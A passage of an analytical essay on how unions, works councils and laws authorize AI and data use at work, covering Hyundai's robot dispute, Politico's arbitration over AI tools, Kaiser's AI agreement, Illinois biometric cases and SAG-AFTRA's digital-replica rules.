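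The union struck 15 times between July 13 and August 21, for a total of 60 hours. *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (The Korea Times, 2026) gives an industry estimate of 55,200 cars not built and more than 2.3 trillion won in lost sales, but *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (Lee, 2026) puts lost sales at more than 1 trillion won.

The robots do not account for all of that. A week before the first strike, Edaily's *현대차 노사 '미래 협약'…AI·배터리·공장 운영까지 노조와 협의한다* (2026) reported that the two sides were close to a special accord on consulting the union about AI and other new business. *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원* (최, 2026) lists pay, bonuses, the retirement age and the reinstatement of dismissed workers as the issues in dispute, but not robots. Lee, however, names new technology as one of the key issues that delayed a deal. The strikes were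 most likely mainly about money, with the robots adding to the union's grievances and its bargaining power.

### What the union got

The tentative agreement of August 25 raised monthly base pay by 100,000 won, less than the 149,600 won the union had requested. Hyundai also promised to hire 500 production workers by the end of 2028. Both sides recognized AI and robotics as essential to the company's future, and Hyundai promised to share information about new projects openly and to work with the union in responding to changes in the industry. Reuters, which saw the agreement, reported that the two sides agreed to discuss employment matters when the company rolls out new businesses (*Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes*, AsiaOne, 2026).

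The reported terms contain no right to block a robot. A duty to share information and hold discussions is only consultation, so the union neither authorized particular robots nor won the veto it had claimed in January. Its sister union at the carmaker Kia got comparable wording about a joint response to industrial change. *현대차·기아, 임단협 잠정합의…파업·진통 딛고 '맞손'* (홍, 2026) reports that Kia was on course for a sixth straight year without a strike. This is some evidence that 60 hours of strikes gained the Hyundai union little on robots in particular, though Kia's management may have settled partly because it saw what happened at Hyundai.

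The union's members approved the deal on August 31. Of 39,638 members, 31,166 voted and 19,183 said yes, which 최 gives as 61.55 percent of the voters and 48.4 percent of the membership. That was enough because, as 최 (2026) explains in *현대차 노조, 임협 잠정합의안 찬반투표 돌입…밤늦게 결과*, the rule requires only that most members vote and that most of the voters approve. The deal also bound the 11,914 who voted no, any one of whom could have stopped it if it had needed unanimity. The World Socialist Web Site, which is hostile to the union's leadership, reads the close result as a sign of serious opposition. The vote can't show what members thought of the robot terms, since they had to accept or reject those together with the pay.

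### Whether bargaining removes the holdout or moves it

Collective bargaining reduced nearly 40,000 possible vetoes to two, the union's and the company's. That is a large gain by Mailath and Postlewaite's reasoning, because the chance of agreement falls as the number of parties grows. But two parties can still misjudge how much the other will concede, and a strike is one way they learn this. A dispute also affects people outside the negotiation. The Korea Daily's *Hyundai Motor and Union Reach Tentative Wage Agreement After 111 Days* (2026) quotes Hyundai apologizing to its parts suppliers, among others, for the disruption.

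So bargaining makes the holdout problem smaller and moves it from individual workers to unions. This is better because a union's leaders have to bring the result back to members who lost wages during the strikes, whereas a single worker who blocks a system answers to nobody. Some of the problem returns in groups that let a minority block certain decisions.

A union's leverage doesn't depend on a written veto either. In *Survival Crisis Halts 'Solo Labor Row'*, Woo and Kim say Hyundai was earlier able to introduce One-Kit, a production method expected to need fewer workers, mainly because the union consented. When the company wants to bring Atlas into a Korean plant, it will have to discuss jobs with the union, and if the discussion goes badly the union may be able to strike again. Its power to refuse will then depend on how many members are willing to lose pay over robots, which is a stricter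 test of how much they object than a vote or a ticked box.

Hyundai's subcontracted workers could lose their jobs to robots as easily as the union's members could, but they had no way to hold out or agree. The union asked the company to bargain about their situation too, and Herald Business reports that the company refused because the subcontracted workers weren't a party to the talks.

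## How unions and works councils agree to AI at work

The agreement at Hyundai bound union members who had voted against it, and many collective agreements also bind workers who never had a vote. The authority to bind them comes from statutes, which determine who may speak for a workforce and how the employer must respond. American law gives this authority to a union that a majority chooses. German law also gives some of it to works councils, which a firm's employees elect to deal with their employer.

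### Majority rule in American labor law

At most private employers in the United States, the process starts with defining a bargaining unit, the set of workers one union would represent. If the union and the employer can't agree on which jobs belong in it, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), a federal agency, decides. The workers in the unit then vote, and the union needs a majority of the votes cast. In a unit of 100 warehouse workers, if 60 vote and 31 of them choose the union, it wins. The NLRB then certifies it as the unit's exclusive representative, so it alone bargains for all 100 workers, including the 29 who voted no and the 40 who didn't vote, and for anyone the employer later hires into the unit. The employer must bargain with it in good faith over wages, hours and working conditions, and whatever they agree applies to the whole unit.

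The U.S. Supreme Court's *J. I. Case Co. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1944) is the leading case on what happens to agreements that workers have already made individually. The J. I. Case Company had offered every worker at its plant in Rock Island, Illinois, the same one-year contract, and about 75 percent accepted. Nobody claimed that the company had pressured them. When a union then won an election at the plant, the company refused to bargain over anything in the individual contracts until they expired. The Court held that the company had to bargain, because an employer can't use individual contracts to delay collective bargaining or to limit what a collective agreement may contain. Nor can a worker sign away a benefit that the collective agreement gives her. The Court compared a collective agreement to a carrier's published rates, whose benefit customers can't give up in their individual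 contracts with the carrier.

Suppose 93 warehouse workers sign forms consenting to pace recording and seven object. The workforce later elects a union that gets the employer to promise to stop. The employer can't then use the forms to justify recording the 93. This helps the 20 who signed out of fear, but it also overrides the choice of the 73 who didn't mind. If the union instead accepts pace recording for everyone, the agreement covers the seven who object, at least under labor law.

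The Court overrode willing individuals because special terms for one worker often come at the expense of a standard that protects the rest. Data spillover makes this argument stronger for AI than for wages, because each worker who sells her pace record lowers the price of her colleagues' records. The Court allowed a collective agreement to leave some matters to individuals, so a union could negotiate a right for each worker to refuse pace recording, if it is possible to record some workers without recording the others.

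The Court wrote that a worker who would rather bargain for herself may vote against a union, "but the majority rules". This answer is weaker for a worker who joined the warehouse twenty years after the vote. She can campaign to remove the union, but that also takes a majority, and unions usually let only their members vote on contracts. On Simmons's view, she never gave the union any authority. Stone and Mittelstadt's test of equal influence is easier to meet, but an old election that nobody repeats doesn't clearly meet it.

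The duty to bargain also doesn't give the union a veto. The law doesn't require either side to make concessions, and after a genuine deadlock an American employer can generally impose its last offer. The union's power over a new AI system therefore depends mainly on the contract terms it has already won and on its members' willingness to strike.

### Co-decision in Germany

German employees may elect a works council at any establishment with at least five permanent staff. A workforce of 100 elects five members for four-year terms, and employees can vote whether or not they belong to a union. Under section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act, the council decides jointly with the employer whether and how to bring in "technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance" of staff, in the law firm Luther's translation. Germany's Federal Labor Court applies this to any device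 suitable for monitoring, according to Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?* (2021). The warehouse scanners would therefore count even if the employer said it wanted them only to track parcels.

Co-decision means that the employer can't go ahead unless the council agrees or an arbitration board decides the matter. Business Location Center's *German Works Council Constitution Act*, a guide for companies, also lists working hours as a subject of co-decision, so the shift schedule needs agreement too. A good purpose doesn't exempt the employer. The IOE, an international employers' organization, describes a German case in which a company used cameras to check that workers kept their distance during Covid-19. The company sent the images abroad, where they were anonymized, but a court still found that it had violated the works council's rights.

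Under the Act, as translated by Germany's Federal Ministry of Justice, a works council may not call a strike. When the works council and the employer disagree, they form a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and an independent chair, whom the labor court appoints if they can't agree on one. The chair doesn't vote at first. If the vote is tied, the members discuss the matter again and the chair joins the second vote. In co-decision matters, the committee's decision replaces an agreement, and either side has two weeks to challenge it in court by arguing that the committee exceeded its powers.

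This procedure removes the holdout problem, since neither side can block a system forever. But the warehouse's pace recording might then go ahead because one outsider voted for it, even though all the workers' representatives voted against it. In that case, the authority for the system comes from the statute, because the council hasn't agreed to it. The workers still get a decision by someone their employer doesn't control, and the prospect of such a decision gives both sides a reason to compromise.

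A works agreement, which is a contract between a works council and an employer, directly binds everyone in the establishment. A worker can't waive the rights it gives her unless the council consents, much as in *J. I. Case*. Either side can normally end the agreement with three months' notice, but on matters that the committee could decide, its terms continue until a new agreement replaces them. The employer therefore can't remove a limit on pace recording just by canceling the agreement. The Act also treats an outside expert as necessary whenever a council has to assess AI, so the council doesn't have to prove that it needs one, but it still has to agree on the details with the employer.

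### The duty to inform workers

Article 26(7) of the EU's AI Act requires much less of employers. Before using a high-risk AI system at work, an employer must inform the workers' representatives and the workers whom the system will affect, but doesn't have to consult them. Annex III of the Act, which lists high-risk uses, includes systems that evaluate workers' performance or contribute to decisions about promotion and dismissal, so the warehouse's pace records and discipline flags would probably qualify.

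The duty doesn't apply yet, either. It was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that entered into force on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that, for the uses listed in Annex III, the obligations in the part of the Act that includes Article 26 now apply from December 2, 2027. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same date. Until then, workers have to rely on other laws. The German Act, for example, already requires employers to tell an employee about planned technology and how it will affect her job. The AI Act leaves stronger national rights in place, including co-decision.

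Information about an AI system still has some value for a worker who can't refuse it, because she can complain to a regulator, behave more carefully or look for another job. The information is much more valuable to a union or works council, which can't bargain over a system it doesn't know about.

### Politico's two AI tools

Politico, an American political news company, reached its first contract with its journalists' union, the PEN Guild, in 2024. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the contract requires the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering must also meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

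The company launched two tools without giving notice. One, Live Summaries, generated coverage of the 2024 Democratic National Convention and the vice-presidential debate. The other, Capitol AI Report-Builder, produced 500-word policy reports for paying subscribers, with headlines and citations to work by Politico's journalists. In August 2024, the guild filed grievances, which are formal complaints under the contract. When these failed, it took the case to an arbitrator, a private judge who decides disputes about what a contract requires.

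According to Talking Biz News, the guild alleged before the hearing that one summary had used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's style guide prohibits. The guild also alleged that the company had quietly removed errors instead of following its usual correction procedure. Techdirt's *Politico’s Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI* plainly sides with the journalists. It reports that Joe Schatz, the deputy editor-in-chief, argued in Politico's defense that journalists' ethical standards didn't apply to the AI because programmers had created it.

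The arbitrator ruled for the guild on November 26, 2025, finding that Politico had given it neither notice nor a chance to bargain over either tool. The company had put the summaries near the top of its home page without human editing and hadn't corrected their factual errors or added missing context. No editor had reviewed the subscriber reports, which contained "glaring errors". He accepted that AI is faster than people, but found that these tools couldn't match people's accuracy and accountability. These details come from the union's account, though the trade press also reported the ruling, for example in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025).

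The two sides then spent months negotiating a remedy. In 2026, NewsGuild announced in *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* that the company would close Report-Builder and not bring back Live Summaries.

The clause did not give the guild a veto. If Politico had waited 60 days, bargained in good faith and had an editor check the output, it could probably have kept both tools. The guild got more than the clause required because it had won the case and the company still had to negotiate a remedy. Fifteen months passed between the first grievance and the ruling, and Report-Builder closed only after the later negotiations. A news company that wanted AI coverage of one election could therefore break a clause like this and not lose the case until after the election.

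Individual consent would have achieved little here. A journalist might have been able to keep her articles out of the reports, but she couldn't have made Politico assign an editor to check them. The clause also happened to protect readers from errors, but subscribers who found the reports useful had no part in the negotiations that ended them.

### The agreement at Kaiser Permanente

Kaiser Permanente, a large American health care organization, took a more cooperative approach with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of its employees. Kochan, Kelly and Minster observed the talks and describe them in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026). Kochan had presented his ideas about involving workers to both sides before the talks, and both could comment on the paper's draft, so the account is well informed but not entirely detached.

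At Kaiser, 17 union and 17 management representatives discussed AI for more than 150 hours. They disagreed most about when workers should become involved. The unions wanted a say from "inception", when Kaiser first decides which problem a tool should solve. Some managers thought the earliest realistic point was after Kaiser had chosen a tool, when it was planning how to introduce it. One also warned that "inception" was so hard to define that promising to involve workers from then would lead to many grievances. The unions also asked for an inventory of the AI that Kaiser already used, and managers replied that this might not be feasible because so many parts of the organization buy their own technology.

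The resulting text, Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *AI and Technology* (2025), gives workers a different role in each matter.

| Matter | What workers or unions can do |
|---|---|
| Ideas for using AI in a department | Propose them through teams of staff and managers |
| AI projects in two or more regional markets | Discuss them and make recommendations in a task force of five union and five management members |
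| AI in hiring, evaluation and discipline | Raise it in the task force |
| New AI that monitors productivity or performance | Receive notice, "per local practice" |
| Effects on local jobs | Use existing rights to notice and local bargaining |

Workers don't decide which systems Kaiser adopts, and neither does the task force, which can only make recommendations. Kaiser just has to inform the union about monitoring, which is probably the most sensitive subject. If the union thinks Kaiser has failed to inform it, it can use only the dispute procedure in its local contract. It might win a ruling that Kaiser should have told it about a system, but the clause gives it no right to stop the system. Kochan and colleagues add that the agreement's opening statement of values, which promises transparency and a role for employees throughout, sets no clear and enforceable limits.

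Most of this is consultation, even though it is part of a collective agreement. But workers have other protections too. An agreement Kaiser and its unions made many years earlier still protects them from layoffs during technological change, and under the new text, discussion in the task force doesn't replace local bargaining.

Kaiser and its unions cooperated on AI but not on pay. The unions struck for five days in October 2025, and one of them struck again in early 2026, for four weeks according to Kochan and colleagues and five according to Kaiser Permanente (2026). Kaiser ended national bargaining and negotiated with each local union instead. In March 2026 the parties attached the AI agreement to every local contract. OFNHP (2026), one of the unions, told members that moving terms into its local contract would let it file grievances over violations. Being able to file grievances probably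 helps more with pay than with AI, because a grievance can enforce only the commitments written in the contract.

### Conditions, compensation, end dates and remedies

A consent form usually lets a worker answer only yes or no. In bargaining, the employer and the union or works council can change the AI system and the terms of its use before anyone answers, so they can reach agreement on a proposal that would have been refused in its original form.

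Suppose pace recording would save the warehouse employer $500 per worker a year but cause each worker stress and fear of discipline equivalent to losing $300. If the employer just asks for permission, the workers refuse. The union proposes that the employer never discipline anyone based on a flag alone. This condition reduces the harm to each worker to $100 and the employer's savings to $450. If the employer also pays each worker $250, each worker gains $150 and the employer gains $200 per worker. Payment alone could also have produced an agreement, but the total gain would have been $200 per worker instead of $350.

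An end date matters because the system the workers accepted may have changed two years later. Kaiser's new contracts last four years. If the warehouse employer makes 48 material changes a year to its AI tools, it will make 192 during a contract of that length. The union would do better to let its permission lapse whenever the vendor changes what the software measures.

The agreement also needs a remedy for violations. At Politico the remedy was arbitration, after which both tools were shut down. A single worker whose employer breaks a promise about her data could sue, but she would have to find the money to pay for the case and risk angering her employer.

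An individual could in principle negotiate all of this herself, and a star programmer sometimes can. A warehouse worker who is one of 100 has little leverage, and some conditions, such as replacing an average-based pace target with a fixed one, can't apply to her alone. A union can also refuse on behalf of all 100 without revealing which seven objected. This partly addresses the Swedish regulator's concern about consent from people who depend on whoever is asking for it.

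### Why employers resist

Many employers think AI changes too quickly to put in a contract. *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?* (Phan Nay, 2026) reports on this dispute in British Columbia, Canada. Crystal Braunwarth, who co-chairs the provincial labor federation's AI committee, says employers have refused to bargain over AI because nobody knows what it is yet and it is moving too fast. The teachers' union says its employer wouldn't even discuss a committee on AI.

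The staff union at the British Columbia Institute of Technology proposed adding AI to its contract's wording on technological change and creating a joint committee. It also proposed requiring the institute to disclose AI surveillance and have a person review AI decisions about hiring and discipline. Chris Hudson, a vice-president, replied that the pace of change made it impractical to agree on wording, and that the institute already had an AI council made up of its leaders. The union was not convinced but dropped the proposals to avoid delaying a settlement, which both sides ratified in May.

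Hudson's argument is reasonable against a contract that names particular products or methods, because those terms could be out of date within months. It is much weaker against a committee, which can meet whenever something changes, or against human review of dismissals, which makes sense whatever software the employer uses. Uncertainty is also a reason for an agreement with an early end date. Braunwarth's union, which represents about 10,000 film and theater workers, has a contract whose definitions of AI date from 2023. The contract requires consultation before employers deploy a tool and protects workers from liability if a tool they were told to use infringes copyright. Braunwarth says it still holds up but needs "a revamp".

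An arbitration board in Ontario rejected a union's proposed AI clause because it found the contract's existing clause on technological change broad enough to cover AI. *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (Canadian HR Reporter, 2026) describes the August 17 award, which set contract terms for 14,000 workers at 57 hospitals. Their union wanted notice whenever a hospital expected to use AI. If the board is right, general wording can govern technology that nobody foresaw, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI changes too fast for contracts to cover. The union may still have lost something, since it would probably have learned more from early notice of every use than it will under the general clause.

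But notice periods can delay useful changes. If each of the warehouse's 48 annual changes required 60 days' notice, about eight would be waiting at any time, and one of them might prevent back injuries. Politico's clause limits such delays by covering only tools that materially affect jobs. Labor representatives at Kaiser argued that early involvement saves time because workers notice design flaws before they become expensive to fix. Some of Kaiser's managers accepted that rushing could lead to costly rework, but the agreement is too new to show whether early involvement makes the whole process faster.

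Employers also argue that management should choose the tools because employers pay for them and answer for the results. Kaiser's managers pointed to confidential dealings with vendors and the specialized knowledge needed to compare products. In Germany, Luther complains that some works councils obstruct technology just to exercise their rights. Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms, says that 80 percent of IT applications could reveal something about their users' behavior or performance. It warns that the broad reading of section 87 disadvantages companies against foreign competitors.

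Those complaints have some merit when a council can delay ordinary office software that nobody intends to use for monitoring. But a rule that depended on the employer's intentions would be easy to evade, because an employer that collects scanner data to track parcels can later use it to rank workers. A better compromise might be to let employers choose and install such software freely but require the council's agreement before they use its data to evaluate workers.

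### Workers without a union

Most American workers have no union to bargain for them over AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026) reports that unions represented 11.2 percent of wage and salary workers in 2025, or 16.5 million people, of whom 1.8 million weren't members. Only 5.9 percent of private-sector workers were union members. The share was 13.6 percent in transportation and warehousing and 0.8 percent in finance. German workers have co-decision rights only if they elect a works council, and many small firms don't have one.

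Workers without a union contract can be treated differently from colleagues in the same company. An executive at the newspaper publisher McClatchy said it would put reporters' bylines on AI-generated content wherever a union contract didn't forbid it, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Workers without a union may still want one. In a 2022 survey cited by the Review, about one in six American journalists belonged to a union, and another 41 percent said they would join if they could.

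One response is to make unions easier to form. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labor movement, supports bills such as the PRO Act, which would strengthen the right to organize, in *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* (November 2026). The Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition*, from October, argues that a higher rate of union membership is sometimes not enough. It recommends sectoral bargaining, in which unions and employers negotiate terms for an entire industry instead of one firm at a time. Hollywood's writers and actors already bargain over AI with an association of studios.

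Sectoral bargaining would reach small warehouses that no union has time to organize. It would also keep employers that accept strict limits on pace recording from losing business to rivals that don't. It could also cover data spillover between companies, which a contract with a single employer can't.

The drawback is that a worker in a warehouse of 20 people might be protected through negotiations she has never heard of, between a union she didn't choose and an association her employer didn't join. Some European governments have long had the power to extend agreements to such workplaces, a practice the U.S. Supreme Court mentioned in *J. I. Case*. An agreement extended this way works much like a regulation, and its authority over that worker comes mainly from the government.

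## What a group may agree to on a member's behalf

Suppose the warehouse union signs a contract that lets the employer replace its badge readers with fingerprint scanners for clocking in. Seven of the 100 workers don't want their employer to have their fingerprints. The contract covers them, but it isn't obvious that they have consented to anything.

The union's signature counts as individual consent only for workers who knowingly left such decisions to it. The union may still have the authority to bind the rest, but that is collective authorization and can't be justified by saying they agreed. The difference matters when a law requires a person's consent and someone has to decide whether a union can give it. Courts in Illinois and the European Union have given groups very different powers over their members' data.

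### Fingerprint clocks in Illinois

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private companies to get written permission before they collect fingerprints, voiceprints, or scans of a hand or face. The permission can come from the person or their "legally authorized representative". Courts have read that phrase as including unions, though it could have meant only people such as guardians.

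In the first important case, workers sued Southwest Airlines and United Airlines, which made them clock in with their fingerprints, saying that the airlines had never obtained their consent. The airlines replied that the unions had consented, "either expressly or through the collective bargaining agreements' management-rights clauses", in the words of the Seventh Circuit's *Jennifer Miller v. Southwest Airlines*. Management-rights clauses, which are common in American union contracts, leave operating decisions to the employer. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighboring states, held that whether the unions had consented was a question about what the contracts meant, according to the summary in Justia's *Miller v. Southwest Airlines Co* (2019). In the airline industry, federal law leaves such questions to a special adjustment board, so the court didn't decide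 this one.

Two years later the same court applied this rule outside the airlines. Five former employees of Kerry said the company had required fingerprints since 2011 without their consent. Judge Easterbrook (2021), in *Fernandez v. Kerry, Inc*, wrote that a union is "the workers' agent" and that workers can't insist on dealing with management directly. He left it to an arbitrator to decide whether the union had consented. The five then asked the court to send the dispute to arbitration. But their lawyer said the contracts didn't let workers demand arbitration if the union was content to do without it, and the union hadn't asked for any. The judges refused to overrule the union on this, and noted that the workers hadn't accused it of failing to represent them fairly.

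The court wouldn't decide whether anyone had consented on the five workers' behalf, and no arbitrator would either unless the union requested it, so the workers never found out.

The Illinois Supreme Court adopted the federal rule in 2023, in a case about hand scans at Roosevelt University. The management-rights clause, reproduced in Reich and Charfoos's *Walton v. Roosevelt University*, let the employer "plan, direct, and control all operations performed in the building". It also listed hiring, discipline and subcontracting, but it didn't mention time clocks or personal data. William Walton argued that the earlier judges had confused two issues. A contract might let an employer choose the clock, but his complaint was that the university had collected his data without informed consent. The court unanimously rejected his argument and held that such a broad clause was enough to keep the claim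 out of court.

Calling the union an agent here is misleading, because a single worker can't tell a union chosen by the majority what to agree to, or fire it, as a client can with a lawyer. The clause is also so general that it would fail the specificity condition even if every worker had signed it personally. By O'Neill's reasoning about tissue and organs, a union that lets an employer run a building hasn't agreed to hand scans.

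The judges did have a reasonable concern. If each worker could bargain separately about how she clocks in, an employer could use individual deals to get around the union, as the U.S. Supreme Court feared in *J. I. Case*. The decisions also leave an arbitrator free to rule for the workers. These points are a good defense of the decisions when a union has actually bargained over the clock, but a weak one when the union may never have considered the matter and the workers can't get a hearing before the arbitrator who could find out.

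The individual right that these workers lost was limited. In Illinois, a worker without a union is entitled to an explanation and a release form, and can sue if she doesn't get them, but her employer can make signing the release a condition of the job. A union could get her something better, such as a badge for anyone who objects to giving biometric data. Reich and Charfoos, who advise companies, recommend that employers negotiate clauses covering biometric data, which would at least bring the issue to the union's attention.

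### A works council chair sues his employer

The leading European case began with a German employee, known in the judgment as MK, who chaired his company's works council. In 2017 the corporate group that owned the company introduced Workday, cloud software for managing personnel records. The works council accepted a trial on conditions. The company could send only certain data, such as names, start dates and work phone numbers, to its parent's server in the United States, and it couldn't use the software to appraise anyone during the trial.

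In *MK v K GmbH* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2024), MK complained that the company had also sent his pay details, private contact information, tax number, nationality and marital status. He also argued that the company hadn't needed anyone's real data because it could have tested the software with invented records. If he was right about this, even the transfers that the works council had accepted were unlawful.

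Germany's Federal Labor Court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, whether a works agreement has to meet the general requirements of the GDPR, including the rule that data processing must be necessary, and whether judges should defer to the employer and the works council about what is necessary. The Court of Justice held that the agreement must meet those requirements and that national courts can review it fully. It accepted that the two sides usually know their workplace well, but said that they must not undermine employees' rights by compromising for economic or practical reasons. It also said that a court must disregard any term that breaks the rules.

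The case ended in May 2025, when the German court awarded MK €200 because he had lost control of his data. Geck and Fiedler explain in *Germany* that the judges didn't have to examine the works agreement because he had narrowed his claim at the hearing. (Barbara Geck appears to be the lawyer who represented the company.) If a warehouse employer had to pay €200 to each of 100 workers, it would owe €20,000, which might be less than it gained by breaking the rule. But regulators can also impose fines, and Geck and Fiedler warn companies not to rely on awards staying small.

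If a works council in Germany agreed to fingerprint clocks, one of the seven objectors could still sue on her own, without the council's permission, and challenge the employer's need for her fingerprint when a badge would do, whereas in Illinois her union's silence could be enough to end the case.

The GDPR also gives a group less power than an individual in one respect. Article 6 lists the grounds on which a company may process personal data, and every ground except consent requires the processing to be necessary for something. A person who consents freely can therefore permit a use that is merely convenient, provided the company collects no more data than the stated purpose requires. A works council can't give that permission on her behalf. Since European regulators doubt that employees can consent freely, there may be nobody who can permit such a use in a workplace.

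Full review makes agreements less reliable. If an employer pays each worker €250 a year in return for pace recording and a court then forbids the recording, the employer has paid for permission it never had. It will probably offer less next time. Judges also know less about warehouses than the people who run them and work in them, so they have good reason to take both sides' explanations seriously, but not to treat them as decisive. Otherwise 93 workers could give up a legal right of the other seven in return for a raise.

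### Digital replicas and synthetic performers

Hollywood's main acting contract leaves different questions about AI to different parties. SAG-AFTRA, the American union for film and television actors, negotiated a four-year agreement with the studios in 2026. The union's magazine, *Summer 2026* (2026), reports that 91.42 percent of returned ballots favored the agreement, but *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026) reports that only about 19 percent of eligible members voted.

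The contract treats copies of real actors differently from invented performers. A digital replica is a computer-made copy of a particular actor's voice or likeness, and a producer generally needs that actor's consent to use one. SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI*, which explains the rules in force from 2023, says the producer must give the actor a "reasonably specific description" of each use. The actor must also sign the consent separately, so that a producer can't bury it in a long contract. A producer must give an actor 48 hours' notice before scanning her, or tell her when she is hired if the scan is less than 48 hours away. The union negotiated better terms for consent than most actors could have obtained alone.

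A synthetic performer looks like a person but isn't recognizable as anyone in particular, and no human provides its voice. No individual can be asked for consent, so the studio has to notify the union and bargain with it. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), the new contract adds a statement that producers don't intend to put a synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" compared with a human actor, including what they could do with a replica of a real actor. If a producer violates these commitments, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than the pay an actor would have received.

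The agreement between SAG-AFTRA and the studios gives the union influence but not a clear veto. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that the two sides didn't define "significant additional value". The studios also rejected a proposal to make producers pay into a fund whatever they saved by not hiring an actor. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month and thinks the delay and the risk of damages will discourage producers.

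| Use | Who has a say | What the studio must do |
|---|---|---|
| Replica of an actor | The actor | Describe the use and get her consent |
| Synthetic performer in a human role | The union | Give notice and bargain |
| Paid license for an outside company to train a public AI system on performances | The union | Give notice and, if asked, discuss the license |
| Replica of a child in a nude or sexual scene | Nobody | Never make such a scene |

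The rule on training licenses requires a studio only to consult the union, so the studio can listen to the union's objections and sign the license anyway. Individual actors don't get a veto over training either. This is a serious gap, since a company that trains on thousands of performances may be able to generate the synthetic performers the union fears. In 2023 SAG-AFTRA told members that it hadn't been able to win a ban on training and that courts were still deciding whether training requires consent.

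The union has used the contract both to extend individual consent and to restrict it. Studios could previously use a replica to dub an actor into another language without asking her, but they will need her consent for films that start shooting from July 2027. The restriction applies during strikes. Under the earlier contract, an actor who had agreed to a use before a strike couldn't stop it during the strike. Now studios may not use a replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the actor could have refused to work. This rule overrides her earlier consent because continued use of replicas weakens everyone on strike.

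Refusing consent to a replica is also easier for a star, who can refuse and keep the part, than for a background actor, who may lose a day's work. According to the union's guidance, a producer can decline to hire someone who won't agree ("The short answer is yes"). The 2026 contract requires producers to have an "articulable business reason" for scanning an actor, but they don't automatically have to tell her what it is.

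### What California lets a representative replace

California's AB 2602 makes representation part of the test for whether an actor's consent counts. SAG-AFTRA sponsored the law, which took effect in 2025. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2602 (Kalra)* (2024) says the law responds to concern that actors were signing away rights without understanding the terms.

Under California's *Labor Code section 927*, a contract clause about replicas is unenforceable only if it lets the replica do work that the person would otherwise have done in person, it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and the person had no suitable representative. A suitable representative can be a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights, if the client signed clearly stated terms, or a union, if its contract expressly addresses replicas.

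| Specific description? | Lawyer or union? | Enforceable? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | No, unless the use fits the contract and the original performance |

The office of Assemblymember Kalra (2024), the bill's author, described a stricter law, saying that it "ensures that performers are giving their informed consent" and that they have a lawyer or union representative. *In a Single Day, California Enacts Five Bills Tackling Digital Replicas* (Perkins Coie, 2024) points out that the wording doesn't require both. An actor without representation can sign away the use of her voice if the clause is specific, and a vague clause can bind an actor who has representation.

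Letting a lawyer make up for a vague clause is fairly sensible, because the lawyer negotiated for this client and could ask what the producer was planning. A union that wrote a contract for thousands of actors doesn't know what one producer will do with one actor's voice. SAG-AFTRA's film contract avoids the problem by requiring a specific description, but another union's contract might mention replicas without requiring one. California still demands more of a union contract than Illinois does, because the contract must expressly address replicas, and a clause about directing the working force would not.

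### Voices and parcels

The actors' contract suggests that individuals should decide about separable uses and groups about the rest. This principle is attractive because it lets each person veto a use only where her veto doesn't stop anyone else. Under it, the Illinois cases look wrong, since an employer can let one worker use a badge while the others use their fingerprints.

Voice cloning is a harder case. Suppose a film has 20 small speaking roles, each paying $1,000 for a day's work. One actor offers a replica of her voice and likeness for all 20 at $100 each. She earns $2,000 instead of the $1,000 she would have made from one role, the studio saves $18,000, and 19 other actors lose $1,000 each. The replica uses only her own voice and likeness, and she has consented to everything. The other actors have no claim to her voice, but they have an interest in what she charges for it because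 her price affects whether they are hired.

The 2026 contract deals with this by making the day rate the minimum payment for a replica that an actor brings to a production. If the minimum applies to each role, the studio pays $20,000 whether it hires 20 people or one replica, so using the replica no longer saves it wages. The actor still decides whether to license her voice, and the union decides the minimum price for everyone. The simple principle doesn't account for these separate decisions because it is based on the assumption that each use raises only one question.

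It can also be unclear whose voice a clone copies. A voice actor may perform a cartoon squirrel that sounds nothing like her. According to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for TV Animation* (2025), a replica no longer had to sound like an actor's natural voice for the contract to protect it, so a studio needs her consent to clone the squirrel too. The successor contract strengthens the AI protections, according to Ray's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts* (2026). But if a company builds a new voice from recordings of 200 actors, one of them can withdraw and the result will sound much the same. Withdrawing protects her recordings, but only a rule that covers all 200 actors would protect her work.

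The warehouse employer can stop recording one worker's speed, so pace data seem well suited to individual choice. But the employer still needs the scans to track parcels, and no worker can reasonably veto that. Storing the seven objectors' scans without their names would respect their refusal in the record, but the employer could still estimate their pace from the other 93 workers' data and hold the objectors to a target based on the average.

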